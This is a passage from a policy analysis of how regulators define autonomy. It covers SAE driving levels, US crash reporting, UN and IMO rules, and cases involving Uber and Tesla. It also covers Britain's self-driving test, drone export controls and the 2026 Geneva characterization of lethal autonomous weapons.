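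- **Fallback** is the response when the system fails or reaches the limits of its design. Either a person takes over, or someone or something brings the vehicle to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop such as one on the hard shoulder.
- The **operational design domain** is the set of conditions a system is built for, such as motorways in dry weather below a certain speed.

The levels follow from who performs each part.

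| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Detection and response | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | driver | driver | driver | not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | driver and system | driver | driver | limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | system | driver | driver | limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | system | system | user who is ready to take over | limited |
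| 4 | High driving automation | system | system | system | limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | system | system | system | unlimited |

At level 1 the system has sustained control of either steering or speed, and at level 2 it has sustained control of both. Automatic emergency braking is level 0 because it intervenes only for a moment. Old-fashioned cruise control is also level 0 because it holds a speed but does not react to the car in front.

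A level 3 system drives by itself within its design conditions. If it can't continue, it alerts the user and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the user takes over. Some level 3 systems can also park themselves on an empty hard shoulder, but they remain at level 3 if they need a person to take over when there is no shoulder. A level 4 system must always be able to reach a safe stop without help, so its user may sleep. A level 5 system can also drive anywhere in its region that a typically skilled person could, although it may have to stop in conditions that would also stop that person, such as a blizzard.

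SAE International warns against treating the level numbers as a ranking. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at level 4 for decades, while a level 3 car in mixed traffic and bad weather needs far more capable technology. A law that imposed its strictest tests at level 4 and above would apply them to the shuttle but not to the car.

### Who watches the road

The step from level 2 to level 3 matters most to regulators, but it may not be visible from outside the car. Two cars can move through the same traffic jam, each steering and braking by itself. In the level 2 car, the driver must watch the road throughout, because the system can't recognise or respond to everything on it. In the level 3 car, the system watches the road, and the person in the driver's seat only has to respond to an alert or an obvious fault such as a burst tyre. SAE calls this being "receptive" and compares it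 to hearing a fire alarm, which people can do without watching the alarm.

Suppose a mattress falls off a lorry in front of a car, and the car's driving automation system doesn't react. If the system is level 2, the driver was supposed to notice the mattress and brake, whereas a level 3 system was supposed to do so itself. SAE describes these roles as technical rather than legal, so a court may still divide the blame differently, but a lawmaker can tell from the level whose job it was to watch the road.

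According to SAE, no set of tests is enough to establish a system's level, because the level depends on what the manufacturer intended the system and its user to do. People can therefore agree on how a car drives and still dispute its level.

The current edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* came out in September 2026. It keeps levels 0 to 5 but gives them new short descriptions. Level 2, for example, is now driver support for steering and speed "with continual driver supervision necessary". SAE changed the descriptions to make the differences between levels easier to understand, but cautions that they are not the definitions, so a drafter who copied them into a statute would be using the wrong text. Citing a particular edition is also safer, because a statute that refers to whichever edition is current would let an engineering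 committee change what the law covers.

The new edition states that J3016 "is not a safety standard". The 2021 edition listed four purposes, including answering questions of scope in laws and regulations. SAE thus expects lawmakers to use its levels to decide which systems a rule covers, but leaves them to decide what those systems must do. SAE also avoids the word "autonomous", partly because some people use it only for level 5 and others for every level.

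### Reporting crashes by level

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has used levels of automation since 2021 to decide which crashes companies must report. Its Standing General Order covers level 2 systems and "automated driving systems", the collective term for levels 3 to 5, but not levels 0 and 1. Manufacturers must report crashes at level 2, and both manufacturers and operators must report them at the higher levels, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving*.

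NHTSA has amended the order three times. The second amendment, in May 2023, introduced a five-day deadline for less serious crashes (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*). The third took effect on 16 June 2025, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The table compares the deadlines under the second and third amendments.

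| Most serious result of the crash | Level 2, from 2023 | Level 2, from June 2025 | Levels 3–5, from 2023 | Levels 3–5, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | 1 day | 5 days | 1 day | 5 days |
| An airbag deploys | 5 days | 5 days | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing | 5 days | no report | 5 days | 5 days |
| Lesser damage | no report | no report | monthly | monthly, if damage probably exceeds $1,000 |

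Suppose a car slides into a guard rail and has to be towed away, but nobody is hurt and no airbag deploys. The manufacturer must report the crash to NHTSA within five days if the car was driving at level 3, but since June 2025 it has not had to report such a crash at level 2. Despite speculation that the new administration would repeal NHTSA's crash-reporting order, Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* found its basic structure unchanged and some of its duties significantly lighter. The order was due to expire in April 2026, and NHTSA planned to replace it with a permanent rule. In a May 2026 notice, NHTSA still described the five-day and monthly reports as mandatory.

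The first published counts, in June 2022, covered about ten months and included 392 crashes at level 2 and 130 at the higher levels. These counts do not show which technology is safer, because the order does not collect miles driven and there were far more level 2 cars on the road. A manufacturer whose cars transmit data automatically also learns of more crashes than one that depends on customers' complaints. A fall in level 2 reports after June 2025 could simply reflect the fact that a towed car no longer makes a crash reportable. NHTSA archives the data from before the latest amendment separately, which should discourage people from combining the two series.

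The order shows what a regulator gains from levels. If NHTSA had drawn a single line at level 3, it would have learned nothing about deaths in level 2 cars. Drawing the line at level 2 would have forced it to choose between demanding monthly reports of minor scrapes from the makers of millions of ordinary cars and giving up those reports for driverless taxis.

### Separate UN rules for assistance and automation

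The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, writes technical rules that many countries use to approve new vehicles. It also has separate rules for levels 2 and 3. Regulation 171, adopted in 2024, covers systems that assist with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible, which corresponds to level 2. These systems must check that the driver is paying attention. Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, was the first for level 3. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads, at first only up to 60 kilometres an hour and later up to 130.

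In June 2026 the forum adopted a general regulation on automated driving systems, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) called the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. The regulation, number 185, covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The forum also amended about ninety existing regulations so that they work for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*.

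GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a parallel text for countries outside the UN approval system. The text requires manufacturers to show that the automated driving system can safely perform "the entire Dynamic Driving Task". They must run a safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and keep monitoring it after sale. They must also write a safety case, a documented argument that the automated driving system is safe enough.

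The phrase about the entire task comes from SAE's vocabulary and marks the boundary between levels 2 and 3. A regulator that requires a safety case needs the other levels less, because the manufacturer has to explain in the safety case where the vehicle can drive and what happens when it fails. The same rule can then cover a motorway system and a city taxi, even though their manufacturers have to prove quite different things. The most useful way to borrow from a levels taxonomy may be to adopt its definitions and its most important boundary, and leave the rest of the scale to engineers.

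### Objections to levels, and the replies

Critics object that levels mix function with responsibility. A level describes both what a system does and what a person is supposed to do, and the person may not do it. If a level 2 system drives so smoothly that its owner starts reading messages, nobody is watching the road, but the system is still classified as level 2. SAE International replies that a level describes expected roles. A driver who neglects the road is still the driver, and a level 3 user who improperly falls asleep is still the person who should respond to the system's alert.

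That reply makes sense for a vocabulary, because it still lets people ask who should have been watching, but it doesn't help a regulator find out whether anyone was. A level 2 driver who has stopped looking is like the bank clerk who approves every refusal, and a rule that relies on such people has to require checks on them. SAE says that monitoring the user is mainly useful at levels 2 and 3.

The scale also mixes the division of work with the conditions in which a system can drive. SAE acknowledges that these are separate dimensions and that it combined them for simplicity. It addresses this by stating the conditions a system is designed for along with its level, as in "level 4, in this city centre, at low speed". A law that mentions only the level leaves out those conditions.

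Critics also complain that one car moves between levels during a trip. On a single commute, the owner might drive out of a side street at level 0, use level 2 on a main road and level 3 in a motorway jam, and then let the car park itself at level 4. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024) describes a struggle to fit such hybrid systems into the standard. SAE answers that a level belongs to the feature in use at a given moment, not to the whole vehicle.

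Classifying a car by the feature in use works well for rules about events such as crashes. Under its order, NHTSA needs to know only which system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. Without the 30-second window, a level 3 crash would count as level 0 if the system handed control to the driver one second before impact. This approach works less well for insurance or registration, because an official has to classify the whole car in advance. Those rules could use the highest level that any of the car's features reaches.

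For scope clauses, the most important objection to levels is that manufacturers can build to just below a threshold. A car that turns at junctions, stops at red lights and navigates across a city is still at level 2 if its maker designed it for a driver who supervises throughout. The maker then doesn't have to prove that the system can handle the whole driving task, and since June 2025 has also had to report fewer crashes. Some companies advertise such cars as "level 2+", although SAE rejects fractional levels because they make it unclear what the driver does and what the system does.

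Any threshold, including a single line, gives companies a reason to stay below it. Levels can weaken that incentive if the duties rise gradually, because a company then gains less by staying below each step. The American order weakens it for serious crashes by requiring manufacturers to report them on the same terms at level 2 as at level 3. A large number of level 2 cars is weak evidence that manufacturers are avoiding the duties at higher levels. A manufacturer may stop at level 2 because its technology can't do more, or because it would rather leave the driver responsible for accidents.

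A rule may even be meant to keep systems below the line, as the US weapons directive perhaps is. For cars, staying below it has risks as well as benefits. Automation bias affects drivers too, so a very capable level 2 car could be more dangerous than a level 3 car that never relies on its user to watch the road. Regulators therefore need to impose real duties on systems just below the line, such as the attention checks in Regulation 171.

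### Ships: from four degrees to separate functions

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, began with levels and then gave them up. In 2018 it adopted four degrees of ship autonomy:

1. A ship with automated processes and decision support, with seafarers on board ready to take control.
2. A ship that people control remotely, with seafarers on board.
3. A ship that people control remotely, with no seafarers on board.
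4. A fully autonomous ship, whose operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

The IMO used the degrees to examine whether its existing treaties would work for such ships. IMO's *Autonomous shipping* describes this review, which was completed for the safety treaties in 2021. The degrees were adequate for that purpose, but they combine the question of who makes the decisions with the question of whether anyone is on board. A ship that plots and steers its own course while a crew maintains the engines could arguably be at degree one or degree four. Borrowing the car levels would not have solved this. National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) reported that people in the field did not think those levels could be transferred directly to vessels, because conditions at sea are so different.

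IACS's *MASS Position paper Rev3* (2023) records that by June 2023 the IMO's safety committee had agreed on other working terms, including "modes of operation". In May 2026 the committee adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, which does not sort ships into degrees. The code defines processes and equipment as autonomous if they are "designed and verified" to determine control actions without human intervention under specified conditions. The mode of operation records whether each function is autonomous or remotely operated, and whether people are on board.

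A cargo ship might therefore navigate autonomously in open water while engineers on shore run its engines and a small crew looks after the cargo. Near a port, a remote operator could take over the navigation. Shahbakhsh (2026), in *Stop talking about degrees of autonomy*, argues that one label for the whole ship hides these arrangements, and that a port needs to know who has authority during the approach. Under the code, each ship's safety certificate comes with a record that includes a summary of which tasks belong to whom. The Defense Science Board had recommended something similar for military systems fourteen years earlier.

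The definition of a "control action" also splits the work more finely than the degrees did, into acquiring information, analysing it, making decisions and implementing actions. Sheridan had reached almost the same four stages in 2000, when he, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens proposed giving each stage its own level. But the code joins the four with "or", so on a literal reading, a radar that calculates by itself whether two ships will collide could count as autonomous equipment, because it analyses information without a human.

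The code's preamble prevents the worst of this by stating that enhanced automation alone does not bring a ship under the code. The scope clause narrows coverage further by applying the code to a cargo ship with systems for autonomous or remote operation "when the Administration deems" that complying with other rules is impracticable or insufficient. The Administration is the government whose flag the ship flies. Despite the word "autonomous" in its title, the code can cover ships that people steer entirely from shore, so the operator of a remotely controlled ship can't escape regulation the way the delivery firm with remotely steered robots could.

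This flexibility makes coverage less certain. A shipowner could read the four degrees and guess which one applied, but under the code the owner has to ask the flag government, and two governments could treat identical ships differently. The code is voluntary for now, which limits the harm. It took effect on 1 July 2026, and the IMO plans a mandatory version for 2032, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). Several delegations called that date unrealistic and suggested 2036, according to IMO's *Report Of The Maritime Safety Committee On Its 111th Session*. In the meantime, the IMO will collect experience from ships that use the code, and it could also compare how governments apply the scope clause.

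## Deciding by capability, design intent or actual use

A design-intent test covers a system whose maker meant it to work without human intervention. SAE International classifies a car by what its manufacturer intends, and the IMO's ship code covers equipment "designed and verified" to act without a human. A drafter could instead use a capability test, which covers any system that can do the task without intervention, even if nobody ever lets it. Another option is a use test, which covers a system only while people let it work without intervention.

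One rule may contain more than one of these tests. Under the US weapons directive, a weapon is autonomous if it "can" select and engage targets by itself, but semi-autonomous if it "is intended to" engage only what an operator has selected. A munition that can find and attack targets by itself, but that its designers intended only for targets an operator has selected, arguably fits both definitions. The definition that states agreed on in Geneva in 2026 uses the words "is capable of", while the EU's AI Act relies heavily on a system's intended purpose.

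### One car under three tests

Suppose a car can drive its owner from home to the office without help, through junctions and around roadworks. Its maker markets the system as driver assistance, and the manual tells the driver to watch the road at all times. The owner answers email for the whole trip.

Suppose a car can drive itself, its manual tells the driver to supervise, and the owner takes a trip without anyone watching the road. The car is autonomous under a capability test, regardless of the manual. It is not autonomous under a design-intent test, because the maker designed it for a driver who supervises. Under a use test, it is autonomous on this trip because nobody was watching. If the owner's sister borrows it the next day and watches the road, it stops being autonomous under the use test, although the car has not changed.

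Conversely, the self-driving car in Schuett's example, which cannot reliably identify pedestrians, would pass a design-intent test but might fail a capability test.

| Vehicle | Capability test | Design-intent test | Use test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable car sold as driver assistance, driver watching | covered | not covered | not covered |
| The same car, driver asleep | covered | not covered | covered |
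| Unreliable robotaxi prototype, trained driver watching | depends on how well it must drive | covered | not covered |
| Finished robotaxi, nobody inside | covered | covered | covered |

A 22-year-old man whose Tesla hit a police patrol car told authorities he had fallen asleep while the Tesla was in self-driving mode, according to KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates*. If his account is right, nobody was supervising a system that Tesla designed for constant supervision.

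### Uber's sixteen Volvos

Uber began offering rides in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco on 14 December 2016, without the permit California requires for testing autonomous vehicles. The state's definition, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber vs. California*, covers any vehicle that can drive "without the active physical control or monitoring" of a person. It excludes driver-assistance features that cannot do this, alone or in combination.

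Uber argued that its cars were not autonomous because each had a trained driver behind the wheel, monitoring it and ready to take over. But the definition depends on what a car can do, not on how a company uses it.

Uber could have made the better argument that a prototype that needs a person to prevent crashes cannot drive without monitoring, at least not for long. On that reading, however, a law on testing autonomous vehicles would cover hardly any test vehicles, because companies test cars that are not ready yet. Twenty companies already held California permits, according to ITPro's *Uber's self-driving trial hits red light in San Francisco*. The state did not yet allow tests without a driver, so people were monitoring those companies' cars too.

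Brian Soublet, chief counsel of California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), threatened legal action unless Uber stopped and applied for a permit. Reuters' *Uber Fires Back at California DMV in Self-Driving Car Spat* (2016) reported that Uber was still refusing two days after the launch. A permit required proof of insurance and cost $150, so the fee is very unlikely to have been Uber's objection.

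On 21 December the DMV revoked the registrations of all 16 cars. *Uber Stops Self-Driving Test In California After DMV Pulls Registrations* (Schneider, 2016) reports that the DMV said it had issued them improperly because the cars were not marked as test vehicles. The DMV could therefore take the cars off the road without first persuading a court that its reading of "autonomous" was correct. After meeting the DMV and the attorney general's office, Uber ended the pilot and moved the cars to Arizona, which welcomed them "with open arms" (Automotive Fleet, *Uber Ends Self-Driving Pilot in San Francisco*, 2016).

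Uber obtained a California testing permit in March 2017, which suggests that it could accept being covered by the definition. A year later, one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The employee who was supposed to be monitoring the car had been looking at a phone.

### Tesla and the supervising driver

Tesla also argued that its cars were not autonomous, and had more success. In November 2020 it told the DMV that the test version of its "Full Self-Driving" software could not recognise or respond to road debris, emergency vehicles and construction zones, among other things, according to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021). In a second letter in December, quoted by The Deep Dive, Tesla discussed City Streets, the feature that steers through ordinary urban traffic. It did not expect changes that would "shift the responsibility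 for the entire DDT [SAE's dynamic driving task] to the system". The final release would therefore stay at level 2, with the driver supervising.

The November letter made a claim about the car's capability, which anyone with a test track could have checked and each later version of the software could have made less true. Because the December letter was about design intent, it could stay true however well the car drove, as long as Tesla kept the driver responsible.

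Tesla also wrote that none of its features, "whether singularly or collectively", made its cars autonomous, according to Carscoops. That wording closely follows California's statute, whose exclusion for driver assistance depends on what the features can do. In practice, the DMV has relied more on design intent. Its testing regulations use SAE's levels 3 to 5 to identify autonomous test vehicles, and SAE assigns levels by what the manufacturer intends. A regulator that uses a technical standard to apply a statute based on capability can therefore end up classifying systems by design intent.

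Because of this classification, customers could use Tesla's software on public roads without the company first obtaining a permit to deploy autonomous vehicles. Companies that test autonomous vehicles in California have had to report collisions and how often the test driver took over, but Tesla did not have to report these for its customers' cars. A DMV proposal summarised by Mondaq could widen this gap. It would require the maker of a light vehicle to test it for at least 50,000 miles in the conditions it is meant for before testing it without a driver, and to meet another 50,000-mile requirement before deployment.

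### A robotaxi that counts as a limousine

California also regulates the business of carrying passengers through its Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). In March 2026 the commission treated Tesla's ride-hailing service in the San Francisco Bay Area as a limousine service, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026). Tesla employees sit at the wheel and use the level 2 software.

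A company in the California Public Utilities Commission's deployment programme for autonomous vehicles must report data on individual trips, including where they took place, and the number of complaints, collisions and traffic citations. The commission also collects data on pick-ups and drop-offs more than 18 inches from the kerb. Tesla reports none of this for its Bay Area service.

Waymo, which runs taxis with nobody at the wheel, and Tesla have argued before the commission about whether services using level 2 systems should face the same rules as autonomous ones, according to Electrek (2025). Both companies have a commercial interest in the answer. In a February 2026 filing, Tesla (2026) agreed with the ride-hailing company Lyft that level 2 vehicles should "remain outside the scope" of the programmes for autonomous vehicles. A footnote in the same filing describes Tesla's service in Austin,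 Texas, as autonomous. EVXL reads the filing as putting both services at level 2, which is hard to reconcile with the footnote. EVXL also reports that Tesla asked to keep the right to advertise using words such as "driverless" and "Robotaxi".

Tesla described its vehicles differently again in Nevada, where one kind of permit requires fully autonomous vehicles. In August 2026 the state authorised Tesla to run up to 5,000 such vehicles in the county around Las Vegas in its first year, and Waymo up to 1,000, according to the Nevada Department of Business and Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026).

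Tesla's descriptions may be honest, since a company can run one service with drivers and another without, and the software may differ. But they also suit Tesla's interests. Calling its service "autonomous" would mean more reports and permits in California, while in Nevada it gives Tesla access to a market.

### What California and Texas have changed

California has so far acted against Tesla's advertising without changing how it classifies the cars. In December 2025 the DMV adopted a judge's finding that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and broke state law. The DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* still calls the features driver assistance, so the decision restricted what Tesla could call its product without bringing the cars under the rules for autonomous vehicles.

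The CPUC (2025) opened a rulemaking in August 2025 whose scope includes driver-assistance systems, and a commissioner proposed a first decision in September 2026. A company that relies on the limousine classification should check what the commission adopted.

Falling within the definition has become riskier for companies. In November 2026 the DMV banned Waymo's vehicles from state freeways as an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). A Tesla owner could still use driver assistance on the same freeways. The difference in treatment may be justified if drivers do supervise the system, but it also gives manufacturers another reason to say that drivers will supervise it.

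Texas had required much less of driverless services. A law passed in 2025 requires companies to get state authorisation before they carry passengers or goods without a human driver. Tesla's level 2 argument is of little use there for a car that carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. In June 2026 EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reported that the new regulations would require licences and emergency response plans, after robotaxis had blocked first responders. That spring, one Waymo car had tried to drive the wrong way in a Houston carpool lane and another had driven into floodwater on a Texas road, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

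### Proving it

A capability test lets an inspector examine the machine without trusting its maker. One unassisted trip proves that a car can drive itself in some sense, but no practical number of trips can prove that it will do so safely everywhere, so the drafter has to specify how well a system must perform, and where. If the rule doesn't specify this, a company can use Uber's better argument, that an unreliable system is not capable at all. The inspector may also miss abilities that the maker has switched off in software.

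Design intent is easier to establish on paper. The maker can declare it before the first sale, and manuals, engineering requirements and advertisements can be used to check the declaration. Sometimes the hardware is enough. *Analysis-Musk pushes regulatory limits with Tesla’s Cybercab robotaxi service* (Roy, 2026) reports that the Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla therefore could not plausibly sell it as help for a driver. Most cases are harder because a car with a steering wheel might be meant either to assist a driver or to replace one, and the maker holds the internal documents that would settle the question.

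To prove how a system was used, an investigator needs records of what the person was doing, such as video from inside the car or a log of when someone touched the wheel. Because these records exist only after a trip, a regulator can't easily use a test based on actual use to decide who needs a permit, but can use one to decide who must report a crash.

### Relabelling

Companies can relabel a system most easily under a design-intent test. Two companies could sell cars with the same sensors and software, and only the one that admitted it wanted drivers to stop watching the road would need a permit. A regulator can make this harder by treating advertisements as evidence of intent. If a company tells customers that a car drives itself but tells the regulator that it does not, the rule could hold the company to whichever statement brings more duties.

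Under a capability test, a maker cannot avoid a rule by relabelling its product, but it might by changing the product slightly. It could program a car to stop unless the driver touches the wheel every minute, then say that the car cannot drive without a human. The requirement is a real limit if drivers must watch the road to meet it, but if they can meet it while watching a film, their supervision is nominal, like that of a clerk who approves every loan refusal. The test can also cover too much, an objection British ministers raised in 2024 about a weapon whose users never let it act autonomously.

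Under a use test, the operator can put a person in the driver's seat, but this adds supervision only if that person watches the road. The safety driver in the fatal Tempe crash was not watching the road just before the collision. A rule that counts a car as monitored whenever someone is behind the wheel would still have counted that car as monitored.

### Software updates

A software update can add or remove a car's abilities overnight. Under a capability test, an update could turn a driver-assistance car into an autonomous one that needs a permit, without the owner doing anything. Drafters can avoid this by placing the duty on the maker, who knows what is in the update, and by requiring a new assessment before a major release. The Pentagon similarly sends a weapon back for senior review after certain changes to its algorithms.

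Under a design-intent test, a system's classification stays the same after an update unless the maker's intent changes. This makes planning easier, but the classification can become badly out of date. For example, a car could remain at level 2 on the basis of Tesla's December 2020 forecast, even after years of improvement in its driving.

An update can change how drivers use a car without changing the maker's instructions or the car's legal classification. If the new version makes fewer mistakes, automation bias may lead drivers to watch less closely, so more trips may go unsupervised. A regulator would notice only if someone were collecting data on drivers' attention.

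The tests suit different duties. Someone has to know before a sale whether a permit is necessary, so a permit rule has to rely on design intent or on a capability the maker has already tested. Rules on crash reports and liability can depend on actual use, because the trip is over by the time they apply and there may be a record of it. A drafter who wants one definition for both purposes has to combine the tests.

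### Britain's self-driving test

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* combines them. A vehicle "satisfies the self-driving test" if it meets two conditions:

1. Someone designed or adapted it so that one of its features "will allow it to travel autonomously", and did so with that intention.
2. It is "capable of doing so, by means of that feature, safely and legally".

A vehicle travels autonomously if equipment rather than a person controls its motion, and no one is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". It travels safely if it meets "an acceptably safe standard", and legally if the risk of a traffic infraction is acceptably low. Officials must judge these criteria for particular locations and circumstances, so a car that meets them on a motorway may not meet them in a village.

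While the inattentive owner answers email, the car is travelling autonomously in the Act's sense, because its equipment is in control and nobody is monitoring it. But it fails the self-driving test because its maker never intended it to travel that way. It is still a driver-assistance car, and the owner remains responsible for watching the road.

Because both conditions are necessary, a manufacturer can stay outside the scheme by denying the intention, much as Tesla did in California. But a manufacturer has more reason to meet the definition in Britain than in California, where doing so only brings extra duties. A British minister may authorise only a vehicle that meets it, and only authorisation lets a company offer drivers a lawful way to stop watching the road. A company that wants to sell that feature therefore has to claim autonomy and prove it. The Act also prohibits certain marketing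 terms for unauthorised vehicles, as the law firm Slaughter and May points out. This makes it harder for a manufacturer to deny autonomy to the regulator while advertising it to the public.

A manufacturer can still sell a very capable car as driver assistance, under a modest name, and leave its customers to bear the risk. The self-driving test does not apply to that car, however well it drives.

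The Act handles updates to authorised vehicles fairly well. A named company, the "authorised self-driving entity", has general responsibility for making sure the vehicle continues to satisfy the test. The minister can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation if the vehicle stops satisfying the test or commits a traffic infraction. An update that makes an unauthorised car more capable brings no similar check, unless the maker adapted the car intending to let it travel autonomously.

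None of this applied when the Act became law in May 2024. The official text marks the part containing the test as "prospective", meaning it was not yet in force, and the government has aimed for full implementation in the second half of 2027. The minister also cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles and it has taken effect.

### Spraying drones: covering both answers

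Export controls on drones show how a drafter can make disputes about whether a system is autonomous irrelevant. Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement, member countries apply a common list of controls to exports of missiles, drones and related equipment. One entry covers drones that can spray, which an attacker could use to spread a chemical or biological agent.

Under item 19.A.3 of the March 2024 list from MTCR (2024), a drone that the list's entries for longer-range aircraft do not already cover is subject to control if it meets one condition from each of these pairs:

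- It has "an autonomous flight control and navigation capability", or it is capable of controlled flight beyond the operator's direct vision.
- It has an aerosol dispenser that holds more than 20 litres, or someone has designed or modified it to carry one.

An update in April 2024 changed only a technical note elsewhere in the list, according to NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

A 30-litre spraying drone that a pilot steers by video from five kilometres away is on the list, even if its exporter argues that the pilot's control means it is not autonomous. To exempt it, the exporter would have to show that it can neither navigate by itself nor fly under control out of the pilot's sight, and a drone that can do neither would be much less useful for an attack. The same wording would have helped the city whose permit rule missed delivery robots steered by video link.

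The drone entry can cover remotely controlled aircraft as well as autonomous ones because a cloud of poison is equally harmful whether a pilot or a program released it. Where the concern is the absence of a human, as with a weapon that chooses its own victims, a rule that included remotely controlled systems would cover many it has no reason to control. The drone entry already covers large crop sprayers, since its note on aerosols mentions pesticides, although it exempts model aircraft made for recreation or competition. A farmer's supplier can probably tolerate an export check more easily than a ban. A manufacturer can avoid even the check by fitting a tank of exactly 20 litres, but an export officer can at least measure the tank.

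## A worked case: the definition states agreed in Geneva in 2026

On 4 September 2026 the GGE adopted, by consensus, a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems, which appears in paragraph 25 of its final report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3). Delegates call it a "characterization" rather than a definition, partly because it places no duties on anyone by itself. They argued over much of the wording in open session, so readers can trace which words changed, who asked for the changes and how the changes affected the range of weapons covered.

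The chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, worked from a "rolling text", a draft he revised during the talks. *Rolling text* (2025), from the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), is the version of 18 December. He issued another version on 5 June 2026 and suggested further changes in August. Transcripts from the United Nations (2026) show that delegates spent most of 31 August on paragraph 25. Speech-recognition software produced these unofficial transcripts, so individual words may be wrong. Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), on EJIL: Talk!, quotes the adopted main sentence from the report itself.

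| Point | December 2025 | June 2026 | Adopted in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of the system | a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components | weapons and "functionally integrated technological components" | weapons and technological components "operating together" |
| What it does | "can identify, select, and engage a target" | the same | "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" |
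| Loss of life | not in the main sentence | not in the main sentence | "in a way that results in loss of life" |
| Absence of a human | no intervention by an operator "in the execution of these tasks" | no intervention by "a human operating the system" | no intervention by "a human being operating the system" |
| Human input that leaves a system covered | setting "the parameters of the target(s)" | determining potential targets or their characteristics | the same |
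| Human input that takes a system out | none stated | determining "the specific target or group of targets" | determining the specific target or "specific group of targets" |

The last two rows come from subparagraph (a). Under subparagraph (b), a weapon stays within the characterization even if someone uses it only to injure people or damage objects. Subparagraph (c) lets states modify the characterization later and add or remove types of system.

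By December the draft definition already covered only weapons that identify, select and engage targets by themselves. Norway called this a big concession, because identification had earlier been an alternative condition and was now required in addition to the others. Norway had accepted the longer list because the draft also made clear that a weapon stays covered when an operator sets the target's parameters. The June version then added an exclusion for targets that people determine, which Norway considered a marked step back.

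The wording about human absence also changed, although delegates on 31 August discussed little more than its grammar. The December draft tied the human's absence to identifying, selecting and engaging targets. The adopted text drops that link, so a manufacturer could argue that a sailor who switches a gun to automatic mode has "intervened" in operating it. Hardly anyone would accept that reading, because it would exempt every weapon that a person turns on. Italy, like the US directive, described these weapons as acting without further intervention "once activated", and including those two words would have ruled out the argument.

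### Parts that operate together

The parts of a weapon can be some distance apart. A radar on a hill may find a target, a computer in a lorry may identify it, and a launcher in a field may fire. Russia wanted the text to cover such arrangements as well as weapons housed in a single unit, and thought "functionally integrated" achieved this. The United States wanted to delete the phrase but had a similar aim. It proposed referring to components "whose integrated functions enable the system" to find and attack a target. This wording was meant to make clear that the system as a whole does these things and no single component has to.

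Israel feared that the phrase would cover outside sources of information that are not really part of a weapon, and suggested "their integral technological components". India pointed out that many such components have more civilian uses than military ones, and it did not want the text to hamper civilian research. Australia said it understood that the text was not meant to cover decision-support systems that supply information to an autonomous weapon.

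That afternoon the chair replaced the disputed phrase with "operate together", according to the United Nations transcript. He said the simpler words conveyed the same meaning and avoided a term that delegations understood differently. Most of those who spoke accepted the change, although the United Arab Emirates thought the old wording was more precise.

Sari doubts that the meaning is the same. On his reading, functional integration limited the system to parts the weapon cannot work without. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without the data, so the station would not be part of the weapon. "Operating together" could describe a much looser arrangement. In a network of sensors, computers and launchers, one drone may find the target today and another tomorrow, so it may not be possible to determine in advance which combination is the autonomous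 weapon.

The words "is capable of" widen the definition further. Read literally, they could cover a sensor merely because it can contribute to an attack. Sari notes that states might then have to include such equipment in the legal reviews that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons. He does not think this breadth is necessarily a flaw, but finds it unclear whether states intended it.

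The chair's explanation supports a narrower reading, but a limit in the text would be safer. The definition could cover only components that perform part of the identification, selection or engagement, which would include a drone that supplies images and probably exclude the weather station. This would work better than covering only the components a weapon cannot do without. If any of three drones can supply the same image, the weapon can do without each of them, so none would be covered.

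### Loss of life

The United States and Russia wanted the main sentence to mention lethality. Russia argued that the group's mandate concerned lethal weapons, and that without such a condition the text would cover attacks that only damaged infrastructure. It proposed "causing death to a person", while the United States preferred "with lethal force". India, Israel and South Korea also supported a reference to lethal force.

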